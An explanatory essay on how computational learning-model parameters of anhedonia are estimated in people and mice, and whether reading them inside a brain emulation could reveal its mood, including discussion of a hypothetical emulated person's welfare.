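# Reading the Computational Parameters of Anhedonia from Inside a Brain Emulation

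## Anhedonia, brain emulation and the idea of reading mood from internal variables

Anhedonia is reduced interest or pleasure in things that are normally rewarding, such as food, company or a hobby. It is a core symptom of depression and also occurs in schizophrenia and addiction. Researchers in computational psychiatry describe mental disorders with mathematical models of learning and choice. They try to explain anhedonia as a change in a few quantities inside a person, such as how much value the person assigns to a reward or how fast they learn from one. Nobody can observe these quantities directly in a living person, so researchers infer them from choices.

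A brain emulation might make the inference unnecessary. It is a simulation of a particular brain, based on measurements of that brain's structure and activity and meant to work the same way. Its whole internal state would be stored in a computer's memory, where an experimenter could look for the same quantities. If those quantities correlate with anhedonia, and anhedonia correlates with bad mood, the experimenter could check an emulation's mood from its internal state.

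### Measuring anhedonia in people and animals

The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Depression* describes the disorder as low mood or loss of pleasure or interest, lasting most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Either symptom can meet this description, so a person with depression may report little sadness, or may be miserable and still enjoy dinner.

Anhedonia, the loss of pleasure or interest, also comes in more than one form. *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* (Schulz, Klaus and colleagues, 2026) traces the older, narrow definition, a decrease in felt pleasure, to Ribot in 1896. Researchers now separate wanting, the drive to pursue a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it.

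Anhedonia in people is usually measured by questionnaire. The Snaith-Hamilton Pleasure Scale has 14 statements, such as "I would be able to enjoy my favorite meal", and respondents mark how much they agree with each. *Temporal Predictions from Anhedonia To Anxiety in Adolescents with Major Depressive Disorder* scores the scale from 0 to 42, with higher totals meaning more severe anhedonia, and describes it as a measure of anticipated pleasure. *Which aspects of anhedonia predict response to pharmacotherapy in major depressive disorder?* describes the same scale as focused on the consummatory stage, meaning enjoyment of a reward already received. The wording fits anticipation better, because respondents have to predict what they would enjoy.

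Schulz and colleagues had 52 patients with major depression and 51 healthy people rate snacks, first from a picture and then when the food was in front of them and when they tasted it. The patients wanted the pictured snacks about five points less than the healthy group did on a 100-point scale, but they liked the food just as much, both before and after tasting it. Higher scores on the Snaith-Hamilton scale went with weaker wanting in advance but not with weaker liking on tasting. Many researchers use that scale to measure pleasure, yet it seems to pick up something closer to expectation. The five-point difference is small and only just reached statistical significance, and the experiment tested only snacks.

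Self-report has other problems. Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, point out that people tend to give the answer they think the questioner expects and to stay consistent with their first answer. They also note that people with depression report much less pleasure than healthy people do, yet the two groups rate sweet tastes about equally. They suggest that an anhedonic person may take longer or need more evidence to reach the same rating. Modelling the steps that lead to the rating might reveal this difference, which a test that records only the final rating would miss.

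Animals cannot fill in questionnaires, so researchers infer anhedonia from their behaviour. In the standard test, they give a rat or mouse two bottles, one of plain water and one of water with 1–2% sucrose, and measure what share of its drinking comes from the sucrose bottle. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* traces the method to Katz's observation that chronically stressed rats drink less sweetened water. Willner and colleagues later added the second bottle and interpreted a weak preference for sucrose as anhedonia.

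A low sucrose preference does not always indicate anhedonia. Verharen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *A computational analysis of mouse behavior in the sucrose preference test*, gave 25 mice a bottle of sucrose solution and a bottle of water for twelve hours and counted every lick. The mice ended up taking about 90% of their licks from the sucrose bottle, but they got there gradually, which suggests that they had to learn which bottle was which. The researchers then fitted a learning model to the choices to separate how much a mouse valued sucrose over water from how fast it learned. When they lowered sucrose preference by controlling particular neurons with light, the drop could come from poor learning rather than anhedonia. A mouse that learns poorly may like sugar as much as any other mouse but not have learned which bottle contains it.

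### What an emulation would expose

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) in distinguishing emulation from mere simulation. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, whereas an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. The paper's example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write convincing new entries in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would most likely invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

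A program that only imitates the drinking habits of a stressed mouse may contain nothing that corresponds to how much the mouse values sugar, in which case there would be no internal variable to read its mood from. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation, but they stress that a model can meet it and still be a poor match for the brain it emulates.

Researchers can observe only part of what happens in a living brain. As of September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best attempts covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and roughly half of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*. Such recordings last minutes or hours, are usually too slow to catch individual spikes, and often require the animal's head to be fixed in place. In mice the limit is about a million neurons,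 around 1% of the brain. Chemical signals are even harder to record, because sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators, substances such as dopamine that change how neurons respond. Mapping a brain's complete wiring requires cutting the dead brain into very thin slices, so researchers can't record the animal's brain activity afterward.

An emulation would remove most of these limits. The program computes every simulated voltage and synaptic strength, so an experimenter can log them all. The experimenter can also pause the run, save the state, and give the same emulated mouse the same test twice with no memory of the first time. But the experimenter can't observe anything the builders left out, and at present builders mostly leave out neuromodulation.

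An internal reading is an estimate of a parameter taken from an emulation's simulated neurons and synapses rather than from its behaviour. A fitted parameter, by contrast, is the value that makes a learning model best predict a subject's observed choices. Researchers can obtain a fitted parameter from a person, a mouse or an emulation, but only an emulation would allow an internal reading.

### From a parameter to a mood

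Four parameters matter most. Reward sensitivity (ρ) is how much internal value a subject assigns to a reward of fixed size. Learning rate (α) is the fraction of the prediction error (δ) that the subject adds to its expectation. The prediction error is the value the subject assigns to the reward it received minus the value it expected. Prediction-error gain (g) is the size of the neural signal, or of its effect on synapses, per unit of prediction error. Inverse temperature (β) is how consistently the subject chooses the option it values more, with lower values meaning more random choices.

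Suppose that an emulated mouse, after a spell of simulated stress, drinks little from the sugar bottle. The argument from there to its mood has three steps:

1. From behaviour or neurons to a parameter. The experimenter fits a learning model to the mouse's choices, or takes an internal reading, and finds a reward sensitivity well below normal.
2. From the parameter to anhedonia. Rewards have lost some of their hold on the mouse, as they have on a depressed person who no longer cares for food or company.
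3. From anhedonia to bad mood. An animal that gets so little from its rewards is probably in a bad way.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Choices alone may not distinguish a mouse that learns slowly from one that does not care for sugar, since both neglect the sweet bottle. Looking at the neurons might distinguish them, but reward sensitivity is a term in a model. Somebody has to show which variable in the brain, if any, corresponds to it, and a good fit to behaviour is not enough to show that.

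A fitted reward parameter can fall for reasons other than anhedonia. Verharen and colleagues found that when mice had ordinary food available during the test, the fitted value of sucrose relative to water fell, and nothing else in the model changed. This is the proposed sign of anhedonia, but the mice were most likely just not hungry. A parameter from one task with one reward is weak evidence about an animal's interest in rewards generally.

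The best data on whether anhedonia implies low mood come from studies of people. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationships between apathy, depression and anhedonia*, pooled questionnaires from 1,419 healthy adults who were not taking antidepressants. Of the 605 who scored as anhedonic, 258 (42.6%) scored as neither depressed nor apathetic. The cut-offs look generous, since they classed 35% of healthy adults in one sample as anhedonic, which is surely more than a clinician would. Anhedonia occurred alone much less often in people with an illness. Among respondents taking antidepressants, only 8 of the 83 with anhedonia had it alone, and of 37 hospital patients with major depression, 83.8% had anhedonia, apathy and depressive symptoms together.

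Anhedonia is therefore a fair sign of low mood in someone already in treatment for depression, but a weak one in a person picked at random. Nobody knows which group is the better comparison for an emulation.

### Emma, and the appeal of looking inside

Reading mood from an emulation's internal variables matters because an emulation might suffer without anyone noticing. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) illustrate this worry with an imagined company in 2080, OpenMind, that builds an emulated person, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company wants her to be safe and useful before it sells her labour. Its engineers test her in virtual worlds, erase her memory and adjust her neural parameters when she makes the wrong choice. Some of the adjustments amount to inducing stress, anxiety or fear alongside unwanted thoughts until she stops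 having them. The engineers also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive. This stage alone lasts about ten million years in Emma's experience and just under two calendar years. In the preprint, Bradley and Saad add that the company monitors both her behaviour and her cognition throughout her training.

Bradley and Saad use the story to gather the wrongs that developers could easily commit, not to forecast what will happen. One remedy they consider is a kind of mood monitor, in which OpenMind could watch Emma's internal states and keep her out of any that correspond to pain and suffering in humans. They have doubts about it, partly because her states may fall outside the known human range, and partly because the company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself.

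Reward parameters could supply only one entry on the monitor's list. Anhedonia is mostly an absence of pleasure, and an emulation could conceivably have normal reward parameters and still be in severe pain.

Asking Emma how she feels would be simpler, but Bradley and Saad expect that a company in OpenMind's position would make sure she says she is happy to be filing taxes. An emulated mouse cannot say how it feels, so researchers would have to test its behaviour, which is slow. In simulations by Verharen and colleagues, the value of sucrose explained only 8.3% of the variation in mice's choices over a two-hour test, and 38.7% over twelve hours. Large brain simulations can also run much slower than real time. Bradley and Saad cite a human-scale model of the cerebellum that ran 600 times slower than the activity it represented. At that speed, a twelve-hour drinking test would take 300 days.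 A mouse brain is far smaller and should run faster, but a measurement that does not require hundreds of choices would still be appealing.

A poorly simulated body could also affect how much sucrose an emulated mouse drinks. Zanichelli and colleagues report that connecting a brain model to a simulated body and surroundings is not yet standard practice. An emulated mouse with poor tongue control or no working sense of thirst might ignore the sucrose for reasons unrelated to reward. Even in real mice, Verharen and colleagues found that swapping the two bottles halfway through the experiment disrupted sucrose drinking for up to two hours. An internal reading would not depend on the mouse's ability to drink, but it would not avoid the problem entirely, because neurons that receive abnormal signals from the body may behave abnormally.

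No parameter can show whether an emulation feels anything. A learning program of a dozen lines has a reward sensitivity and a learning rate, but setting its reward sensitivity close to zero does not make it sad. These parameters describe how a system learns and chooses, and they would be the same whether or not the system had any experience. Bradley and Saad stipulate in their story that the science of 2080 strongly suggests a perfect emulation would be conscious. Zanichelli and colleagues do not discuss consciousness in their report.

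Sandberg (2016), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, calls the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat them. BioEdge (2026) quotes his advice to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. Under that assumption, if an emulated mouse feels anything at all, a reading of its internal variables might help to show whether it feels bad.

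## How learning models turn rewards into choices

In an emulated mouse, an experimenter would look for the parameters of a learning model simple enough to calculate by hand. The model stores the reward that the animal expects from each option and corrects that estimate after every try. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an early version in 1972. In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) applied a variant to depression. This variant includes a term for how much the reward is worth to the subject, and studies of anhedonia often use it.

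### One trial, step by step

Suppose that a mouse can drink from a left spout or a right one. The left spout gives a drop of sugar water on some visits and nothing on others. The right one never gives anything. Write r = 1 for a visit that ends in sugar and r = 0 for one that doesn't, and let Q be the reward that the mouse expects from the left spout. Each trial has three steps:

1. The prediction error is the value of what the mouse got minus what it expected: δ = ρr − Q.
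2. The expectation moves by a fraction of that error: Q ← Q + αδ.
3. The new expectation sets the odds of the next choice: P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q − Q_right))).

The third formula is the two-option case of the softmax function. It depends only on the difference between the two expectations, multiplied by β. When β is zero, the mouse is equally likely to choose either option, and when β is very large, it nearly always chooses the one with the higher expectation.

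With ρ = 1, α = 0.2 and β = 3, the mouse goes left 77% of the time if Q is 0.4 for the left spout and 0 for the right. If it gets sugar on the left, δ is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the left spout's Q rises by a fifth of that, to 0.52. The chance of going left next time is now 83%. If the next visit to the left spout gives no sugar, δ is −0.52, Q drops to about 0.42, and the chance falls to 78%.

Lowering the reward sensitivity ρ shrinks the reward values the mouse can learn to expect. Sugar is worth little to the mouse, so it never learns to value the left spout much more than the right one, and it keeps choosing the two about equally often however long it practises. Robinson and Chase add that if the task also lets an animal do nothing, low sensitivity should make it wait or groom itself at random.

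A low learning rate (α) makes the mouse slow to discover the sugar and slow to give up on it. If the left spout runs dry when its Q is 0.75, ten visits bring Q down to 0.08 at a learning rate of 0.2 but only to 0.45 at a rate of 0.05, so for a while the slower learner will look keener.

A mouse with a low β may know which spout has the sugar and want it as much as any other mouse does, but its choices follow its expectations only loosely.

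### Why weak reward and slow learning look alike at first

Now let the left spout pay out on 75% of visits, and start Q at 0. Chance gives every mouse a different run of luck, but the average path has a simple formula. An average visit brings a value of 0.75ρ, so each update moves the average Q a fraction α of the way toward 0.75ρ. The remaining distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − α each time. After n visits,

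expected Q = 0.75ρ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ).

| Visits to the left spout | Comparison mouse (ρ = 1, α = 0.2) | Low reward sensitivity (ρ = 0.5, α = 0.2) | Slow learning (ρ = 1, α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

After ten visits, with β = 3 and expectations at these averages, the mouse with low reward sensitivity goes left 73% of the time and the slow learner 71%, against 88% for the comparison mouse. A researcher who stopped there might call both impaired mice anhedonic. The slow learner overtakes the mouse with low reward sensitivity on the 13th visit. After 100 visits, the slow learner and the comparison mouse both go left 90% of the time, while the mouse with low reward sensitivity has leveled off at 75%.

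Huys and colleagues also say that reward sensitivity determines the level at which learning settles, while the learning rate, which they write as ε, determines how fast it gets there. An experiment can therefore separate the two from choices alone if it runs long enough and records many choices.

### What choices cannot separate

More visits won't help with the prediction-error gain, g. Suppose that something in the brain multiplies the prediction error by g before it changes the expectation. Then

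Q + α(gδ) = Q + (αg)δ,

and the right-hand side is the ordinary update with a learning rate of αg. The slow learner in the table could have a learning rate of 0.05 and a normal error signal. It could equally have a learning rate of 0.2 and an error signal at a quarter of normal strength. Both versions make the same choices with the same probabilities forever.

A fault before the subtraction has a different effect from one after it. Reward sensitivity multiplies only the reward, so lowering it changes the point at which reward and expectation balance. The gain multiplies the whole difference, so lowering it makes the mouse take longer to reach the balance point but does not move that point, because a difference of zero stays zero whatever the gain. Dopamine cells appear to fire roughly in proportion to δ, so Huys and colleagues expected a change in the dopamine released per spike, or in the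 sensitivity of the cells receiving it, to look like a change in learning rate.

This equivalence holds only if the gain is the same for good and bad surprises. If the gain halves for positive errors only, the average expectation in the example settles where 0.75 × ½ × (1 − Q) = 0.25 × Q, which gives 0.60 instead of 0.75. The fault in the error signal lowers the plateau, so the mouse starts to resemble one with low reward sensitivity. The terminology adds to the confusion, because Robinson and Chase list a reduced learning rate for rewards as "reduced reward sensitivity" in their table of parameters that anhedonia might alter.

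Reward sensitivity and inverse temperature have a similar problem. For any positive number k, a second mouse could have a reward sensitivity of kρ, an inverse temperature of β/k, and starting expectations k times the first mouse's. If both mice make the same choice and get the same result, the second mouse's prediction error is kρr − kQ = kδ, and its new expectation is kQ + αkδ = k(Q + αδ). Its expectations therefore stay k times the first mouse's after every visit. The choice rule multiplies expectations by the inverse temperature, and (β/k) × kQ = βQ, so the two mice have identical choice probabilities after any shared history.

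If the starting expectations are zero, only the product ρβ affects behaviour. A mouse with ρ = 0.5 and β = 3 behaves like one with ρ = 1 and β = 1.5, even though it values sugar half as much and chooses twice as consistently for a given difference in value. Huys and colleagues have no separate β in their choice rule, so their ρ reflects both reward sensitivity and choice consistency. *A Computational View on the Nature of Reward and Value in Anhedonia* (Huys and Browning, 2022) accordingly treats lower reward sensitivity and noisier choice as equivalent descriptions of the usual finding in anhedonic people.

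A second reward can help distinguish lost value from noisy choice if only one of the two rewards has lost its value. A mouse that no longer likes sugar will come to prefer seeds, a reversal that noise alone can't produce. But broad anhedonia lowers the value of sugar and seeds together, so the preference between them can't distinguish the two explanations. Something that keeps its value, such as the effort of climbing to the spout, would be a better basis for comparison.

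Access to the inside of an emulation could in principle settle both ambiguities, but only if the brain keeps the terms separate. To separate g from α, an experimenter would find simulated cells whose firing follows the prediction error, measure how strongly they fire for an error of known size, and measure how much the synapses change for a given amount of firing. To separate ρ from β, the experimenter would record the response to a drop of sugar, which should be weak in a mouse with low ρ but normal in a mouse with low β, where the randomness should enter later, between expectation and choice.

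Another difficulty is that internal value has no natural unit, which is why the proof with k works. Forty spikes in response to a drop of sugar can't be judged high or low without a comparison. The obvious comparison is the same emulated mouse before the stress, restored from a saved state. A second mouse would be a poorer standard because its cells might fire more for everything.

### Needs that compete with each other

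An exact reading of ρ would still not explain why it is low. Huys and Browning criticize the usual models for only redescribing the symptom. Anhedonic people behave "as if" rewards were smaller, and a lower ρ just restates this. The basic equation can't even explain why water is worth more to a thirsty animal, so the modeller has to enter the higher reward by hand.

In the studies that Huys and Browning review, people with depression or anhedonia were worse at telling pleasant smells and tastes apart but did not consistently enjoy them less. This counts against the simplest explanation of anhedonia, a dulled response to pleasant sensations, which predicts lower ratings even when there is nothing to learn. Depressed people more reliably show a weaker response to pictures and films. A viewer has to work out what is good about a film, which suggests that depressed people may have trouble with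 that step.

Huys and Browning describe several people who turn down an invitation to the same party. One did not enjoy the last party, another enjoyed it but came home exhausted, and a third enjoyed it but still expects to be bored. Only the first clearly has a low response to reward. A fourth would probably enjoy the party but is worried about work. Huys and Browning explain this case with an older idea, that reward is the reduction of a need.

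In this theory, each need is a dimension, and a person's state is a point in the resulting space. The reward from an event is how much closer it brings the person to the point where they lack nothing. Suppose someone is three units short of company and content at work, and a party supplies one unit of company. The distance falls from 3 to 2, so the party has a reward of 1. If the same person is also four units short at work, the distance falls from √(3² + 4²) = 5 to √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47, so the reward is only 0.53. The party relieves the same amount of loneliness in both cases, but the shortfall at work cuts its reward nearly in half. A researcher who fitted the simple model to this person's choices about parties might well report low reward sensitivity.

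The result depends on how the model combines needs. If the distance were the sum of the shortfalls, it would fall from 7 to 6 and the party would still give the full reward of 1. Huys and Browning find that worry reduces the reward whenever the exponent in the distance formula is above 1 (it is 2 in ordinary geometry).

The exponent also affects the value of rewards that serve several needs at once. Suppose a work party adds one unit of company and one of work success, while staying late at the office adds two units of work success. For a person equally short of both, the party is more rewarding in ordinary geometry, but staying late is more rewarding if the exponent is below 1. Someone with a low exponent might therefore pass up many activities that do a little good in several ways, even though they respond normally to any single reward.

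Huys and Browning support this account with worked illustrations but do not test it on patients. It is still relevant to emulations, because the builders could create an unmet need by accident. If a simulated mouse were always cold because its fur was modelled badly, sugar would be less rewarding to it on this theory, even if its reward circuits were healthy. A low internal reading would then be a valid sign that something was wrong with the mouse, but the remedy would be to warm it. The experimenter could test this by restoring the saved state, removing the cold and offering the same sugar again.

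### Beliefs and goals

Most pleasant events are welcome because of what they lead to, not because they satisfy a bodily need, so their value depends on what a person believes will happen next. Huys and Browning write V(s) for the long-run reward someone expects from a situation s, and suggest that the pleasure of moving to a new situation s′ follows the change, V(s′) − V(s). Suppose a good interview raises an applicant's estimated chance of getting a job from 20% to 60%. The interview is then worth 40% of the job's value. An equally good interview is worth nothing to an applicant who remains certain of rejection.

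They use this to describe helplessness. A person's beliefs form a network of situations, linked by which can lead to which. If the person sees no path from the present to anything they care about, no available step raises V, and none is enjoyable. Doubting one's ability to follow the path has a similar but milder effect, since actions that may not work are less reliable ways to get closer to the goal.

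Beliefs can also lower the value of an event through the thoughts that come with it. In one simulation, the thought of going to a party leads to a chain of thoughts, some pleasant (dancing, making friends) and some unpleasant (a panic attack, rejection). If a pleasant thought leads to another pleasant one only 10% of the time, and an unpleasant thought leads to another unpleasant one 90% of the time, then in the long run nine in ten thoughts are unpleasant. If the two percentages are swapped, nine in ten are pleasant. The thought of the party itself has the same small positive reward in both cases, but its total value can be strongly negative in the first and strongly positive in the second.

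Two people with these different chains of thought might enjoy the party equally once they got there. But they would have to imagine the party to answer a questionnaire about how much they would enjoy it, so their answers would differ. This would fit Schulz and colleagues' snack experiment, where the patients differed from healthy people in wanting but not in liking.

Hall, Browning and Huys (2024), in *The computational structure of consummatory anhedonia*, extend the idea to enjoyment in the moment. They ask how the brain constructs a reward, and propose that the felt pleasure of an event reflects progress toward a goal. Stress and discouraging beliefs could then reduce pleasure without damaging the basic capacity for it. In this account, a low ρ results from how the person judges their progress.

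*Goal progress shapes hedonic experience*, a preprint, tests the theory in three experiments with 500 people in total, including a preregistered replication. Progress toward a current goal was associated with more pleasure, depending on how close the goal was, and more important goals produced a stronger response. Changing the structure of people's beliefs also changed how they felt. The results so far support goal progress as a source of pleasure, but they don't establish that anhedonic people have lost pleasure for this reason.

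In *What's the Goal?*, Migó and Treadway (2026) think the trouble may start earlier, with the choice of goal. Someone who never exercises and resolves to do two hours every morning will soon fail. After enough failures, the person may correctly learn that effort brings no progress and stop trying. Learning that works well would then have made them less motivated. Migó and Treadway also argue that behavioural activation, a therapy that gets depressed people to do rewarding things again, depends on an intact ability to learn from reward. But the therapy seems to need only a good enough ability to learn, so its success is weak evidence that learning is normal.

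This argument complicates fitting models to choices, because the researcher decides that money or points are the reward, while a participant may mainly want to avoid looking foolish. That participant could make the same choices as someone with low reward sensitivity. An emulated mouse may also be pursuing something other than the sugar.

The learning rate can also depend on beliefs. *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations* reports that people with more anhedonia began a task expecting its rules to change less often, although the effect was small. Someone who expects stable rules has good reason to give each surprising outcome less weight. A model that omits this expectation might fit the same behavior with a low learning rate.

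### Limited memory for what to do

Bari, Krystal and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Informed Insights Into Anhedonia and Treatment by Kappa Opioid Receptor Antagonism*, consider a different cause, a shortage of memory. A policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, takes more memory to store the more detailed it is. A person short of memory will therefore respond to fewer differences between situations, including differences in reward, and may appear insensitive to reward.

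Their experiments use a deliberately difficult game. A cartoon face appears for a tenth of a second with a short or a long mouth, 11.5 or 13 millimetres wide, and the player presses one of two keys to report which. Correct answers earn money 60% of the time for one mouth and 20% of the time for the other. If the two mouths are equally common, a perfect player wins on 40% of trials and needs one bit of memory, enough to tie each mouth to its own key. A player who ignores the faces and always presses the key that pays more often wins on 30% and needs no memory. Pressing at random wins on 20%. A player with little memory therefore benefits from favouring the key that pays more often.

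Bari and colleagues call this habit perseveration, and the best amount of it depends on how much memory a player uses. Players can fall short by using little memory or by earning less than they could with the memory they use. The researchers call the second shortfall inefficiency. Their model adds a habit term, with its own learning rate, to the softmax rule. It also contains a parameter β, which they link to memory capacity. As in the proof above, changing β is equivalent to scaling the reward, so if limited memory caused anhedonia, the anhedonia could look exactly like low reward sensitivity.

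They first reanalysed a drug trial. Over eight weeks, 24 people with anhedonia took a drug that blocks kappa opioid receptors and probably raises background dopamine levels, while 31 took a placebo. All 55 played the game before and after. The drug group's memory use rose by 0.028 bits, while the placebo group's fell by 0.025. The drug group also became more efficient, and its winnings improved by about three rewards per hundred trials relative to the placebo group's. In the fitted model, both β and the learning rate for habits rose with the drug. A theory of limited memory also predicts that using more memory takes more time, and the drug group did slow down slightly, while the placebo group sped up by 59 milliseconds. However, the drug group had more severe anhedonia at the start.

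The drug had already reduced anhedonia in the original trial, so Bari and colleagues looked for the change associated with the symptom. Among 100 people who played online, those with higher anhedonia scores did not use less memory or have a lower β. They were less efficient because they developed too weak a habit of pressing the better-paying key. The results were similar when 41 patients with depression or bipolar disorder were compared with 25 healthy people: the groups differed clearly in efficiency but not in memory. The data therefore count against limited memory as the cause of anhedonia, even though the drug seems to increase memory.

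One weakness of the model is that it assumes players saw each mouth clearly, which they can't have done in a tenth of a second. Some of what it attributes to limited memory must be due to limited perception, although Bari and colleagues show that poor perception alone can't explain how people played.

Huys and colleagues had used the same game and linked anhedonia to a low ρ. Their model had no habit term, so a weak habit of pressing the more rewarding key could have lowered the fitted ρ. If Bari and colleagues are right, an experimenter who measured only the value of rewards in an anhedonic emulation might find nothing unusual.

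## What fitted parameters show in depressed people and stressed animals

The main evidence that anhedonia lowers reward sensitivity comes from the cartoon-mouth game. Huys and colleagues pooled six experiments that used it, with 392 sessions from 313 people. Three dealt with depression. One compared healthy volunteers with high and low depression scores, another compared depressed patients with healthy people, and the third tested people who had recovered from depression. The other three experiments tested people with bipolar disorder who were in a normal mood, volunteers given a single dose of pramipexole or a placebo, and volunteers threatened with electric shocks that never came.

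In this task, players press one of two keys to report whether a cartoon face has a short or long mouth. Correct answers pay 75% of the time for one mouth length and 30% of the time for the other, and nobody tells the players about the difference. Over 300 trials, players usually develop a bias toward the key that pays more often. This bias is often weaker in depressed people, but low reward sensitivity and slow learning can both weaken it, so Huys and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player's sequence of choices.

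Their model adds two terms to the basic one. The first measures how closely the player follows the instruction to report the mouth. The second measures how firmly the player ties a reward to the mouth that came before it, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means completely. The average for the second term was 0.53, so most players learned that one key paid well and hardly connected the money with the mouths.

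Among the 255 people who had filled in all the questionnaires, those who scored higher on a scale of anhedonic depression had a lower fitted ρ (p = 0.005 after correction for eight comparisons). This main result depends on one questionnaire, because a second anhedonia score, from the Beck Depression Inventory, had no reliable link with ρ. The learning rate had no reliable association with any measure of anhedonia.

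Linking anhedonia to ρ also depends on separating ρ from the learning rate, because the two parameters partly compensate for each other. People with a high fitted ρ tended to have a low fitted learning rate (a correlation of −0.41). Huys and colleagues removed the part of ρ that the learning rate could predict, and the link with anhedonia remained. They also used the fitted model to simulate the whole dataset 70 times and repeated the analysis on each simulated dataset. The link between anhedonia and ρ had a median p-value of 0.04 in these simulations, against 0.71 for the learning rate. Because 0.04 is so close to the usual threshold of 0.05, a repeat of the study at the same size could easily miss the effect.

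The comparisons between groups were less conclusive. For each experiment, the researchers fitted one model in which the two groups could differ in ρ and another in which they could differ in learning rate. The ρ model did much better when comparing depressed patients with healthy people, and the most anhedonic fifth of participants with the least anhedonic fifth. But neither model clearly beat one in which the groups did not differ. If depressed people differ in one of the two parameters, ρ is the better candidate, but the group data don't establish that they differ. Huys and colleagues suggest that their method may penalise the extra parameters too heavily.

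Pramipexole had the opposite effect, lowering the learning rate more than ρ. The drug mimics dopamine, and some psychiatrists prescribe it for depression that resists other treatment. The experiment used a low dose, which researchers think mainly makes dopamine cells release less dopamine in response to surprises. Huys and colleagues had expected a weaker dopamine signal to slow learning, but the result comes from only 24 people.

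People who had recovered from depression showed only weak signs of a low ρ, which Huys and colleagues take to mean that ρ reflects a person's current state rather than a lasting trait. If so, ρ would be better suited to reading mood. *Depression is associated with reduced outcome sensitivity* (Pulcu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) supports the general picture with a different task, in which the sizes of rewards and punishments drifted over time. The participants were 40 currently depressed people, 39 who had recovered and 40 healthy volunteers.

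### Two ways of pooling 27 studies

Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, collected 27 studies that had fitted learning models to people's choices, including the one by Huys and colleagues. The studies had 3,085 participants, 1,242 of them patients. Pike and Robinson first ran a conventional meta-analysis, which averaged the differences between patients and healthy people. This worked poorly because the studies used different tasks and models, and no parameter appeared in all of them.

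They then tried a second method. They put each participant's fitted parameters back into the model they came from and had that model play five new games, the same five for everyone. They fitted a common set of learning models to all the simulated choices and compared the groups again. The table gives both sets of results as patients minus healthy people, in standard deviations.

| Parameter | Studies that fitted it | Conventional analysis | Simulation analysis |
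|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | 19 | −0.215 | 0.003 |
| Learning rate for rewards | 14 | −0.152 (not significant) | −0.021 |
| Learning rate for punishments | 14 | −0.037 (not significant) | 0.107 |
| Single learning rate | 9 | 0.196 (not significant) | 0.041 |

In the conventional analysis, patients had a slightly lower inverse temperature, meaning their choices were noisier. A randomly chosen patient would have a lower value than a randomly chosen healthy person about 56% of the time. In the simulation analysis, this difference disappeared, and patients instead learned faster from punishments. Pike and Robinson tentatively conclude that how patients learn from outcomes may matter more than how much they like or dislike them.

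The two methods can disagree partly because only 19 of the 27 studies reported an inverse temperature, while the simulations used all 27. Simulating everyone's choices in new games can also hide a real difference. Suppose patients have a β of 8 and healthy people a β of 10, and one option in the new game is worth 0.5 more than the other. The patients will choose it 98.2% of the time and the healthy people 99.3%, a difference that is hard to detect in a short game. In their own checks, Pike and Robinson found that their method was worse at recovering differences in sensitivity and generally underestimated effects.

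A simulation also can't restore what the original model left out. Thirteen of the studies did not fit separate learning rates for rewards and punishments. Simulated players with only one rate learn equally fast from both, so these studies add no direct evidence about punishment. The 14 studies that did fit separate rates showed almost no difference in punishment learning when averaged directly, although the uncertainty range included 0.107.

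The published confidence interval for the simulated punishment result, 0.107 to 0.108, is far too narrow because the analysis treated the simulations as about 15 million observations, when they all derive from the same 3,085 people. With groups of this size, chance differences in who took part would alone give a margin of about 0.07 either way.

The conventional result therefore seems the safer of the two, but it doesn't show that patients value rewards less. Low reward sensitivity would produce the same pattern, but so might poor concentration, which Pike and Robinson note is common in these patients. The studies also selected patients by diagnosis, and many may not have been anhedonic, so a small average difference could hide a larger one among those who were.

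### Newer studies of anhedonia and choice

In *Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making in Depression in Adolescents and Young Adults*, Cheng, Moser and colleagues (2025) returned to the cartoon-mouth game with a model that also uses reaction times. In this model, evidence builds up for one answer or the other until it reaches a threshold, and then the player presses a key. What the player has learned about the keys can shift the starting point, so that the player leans toward the better-paying key before the mouth appears, or it can make evidence for that key build up faster.

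The study tested 726 people aged 13 to 31 and compared 121 who had a depressive disorder with 275 who had no psychiatric history. Learned value shifted the starting point less in the depressed group (p = 0.01), by a little under 0.3 standard deviations. Learning rates did not differ significantly. The starting-point difference was also present among adolescents aged 13 to 19, but not in the smaller group of older participants.

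This looks much like the low ρ of Huys and colleagues, because past rewards influence choice less in both cases. But if the money were worth less to depressed players, all their learned values would shrink, and both effects of value should weaken. Cheng and colleagues detected a change only in the starting point. Their game measured the other effect less reliably, so it may have weakened unnoticed. Still, the result raises the possibility that depressed players learn which key pays better and value the money normally, but prepare less to press that key.

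Anhedonia itself was instead associated with gathering evidence about the mouths slightly more slowly, regardless of reward. The correlation was −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. The researchers examined nine measures, and neither this result nor the one for the starting point would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

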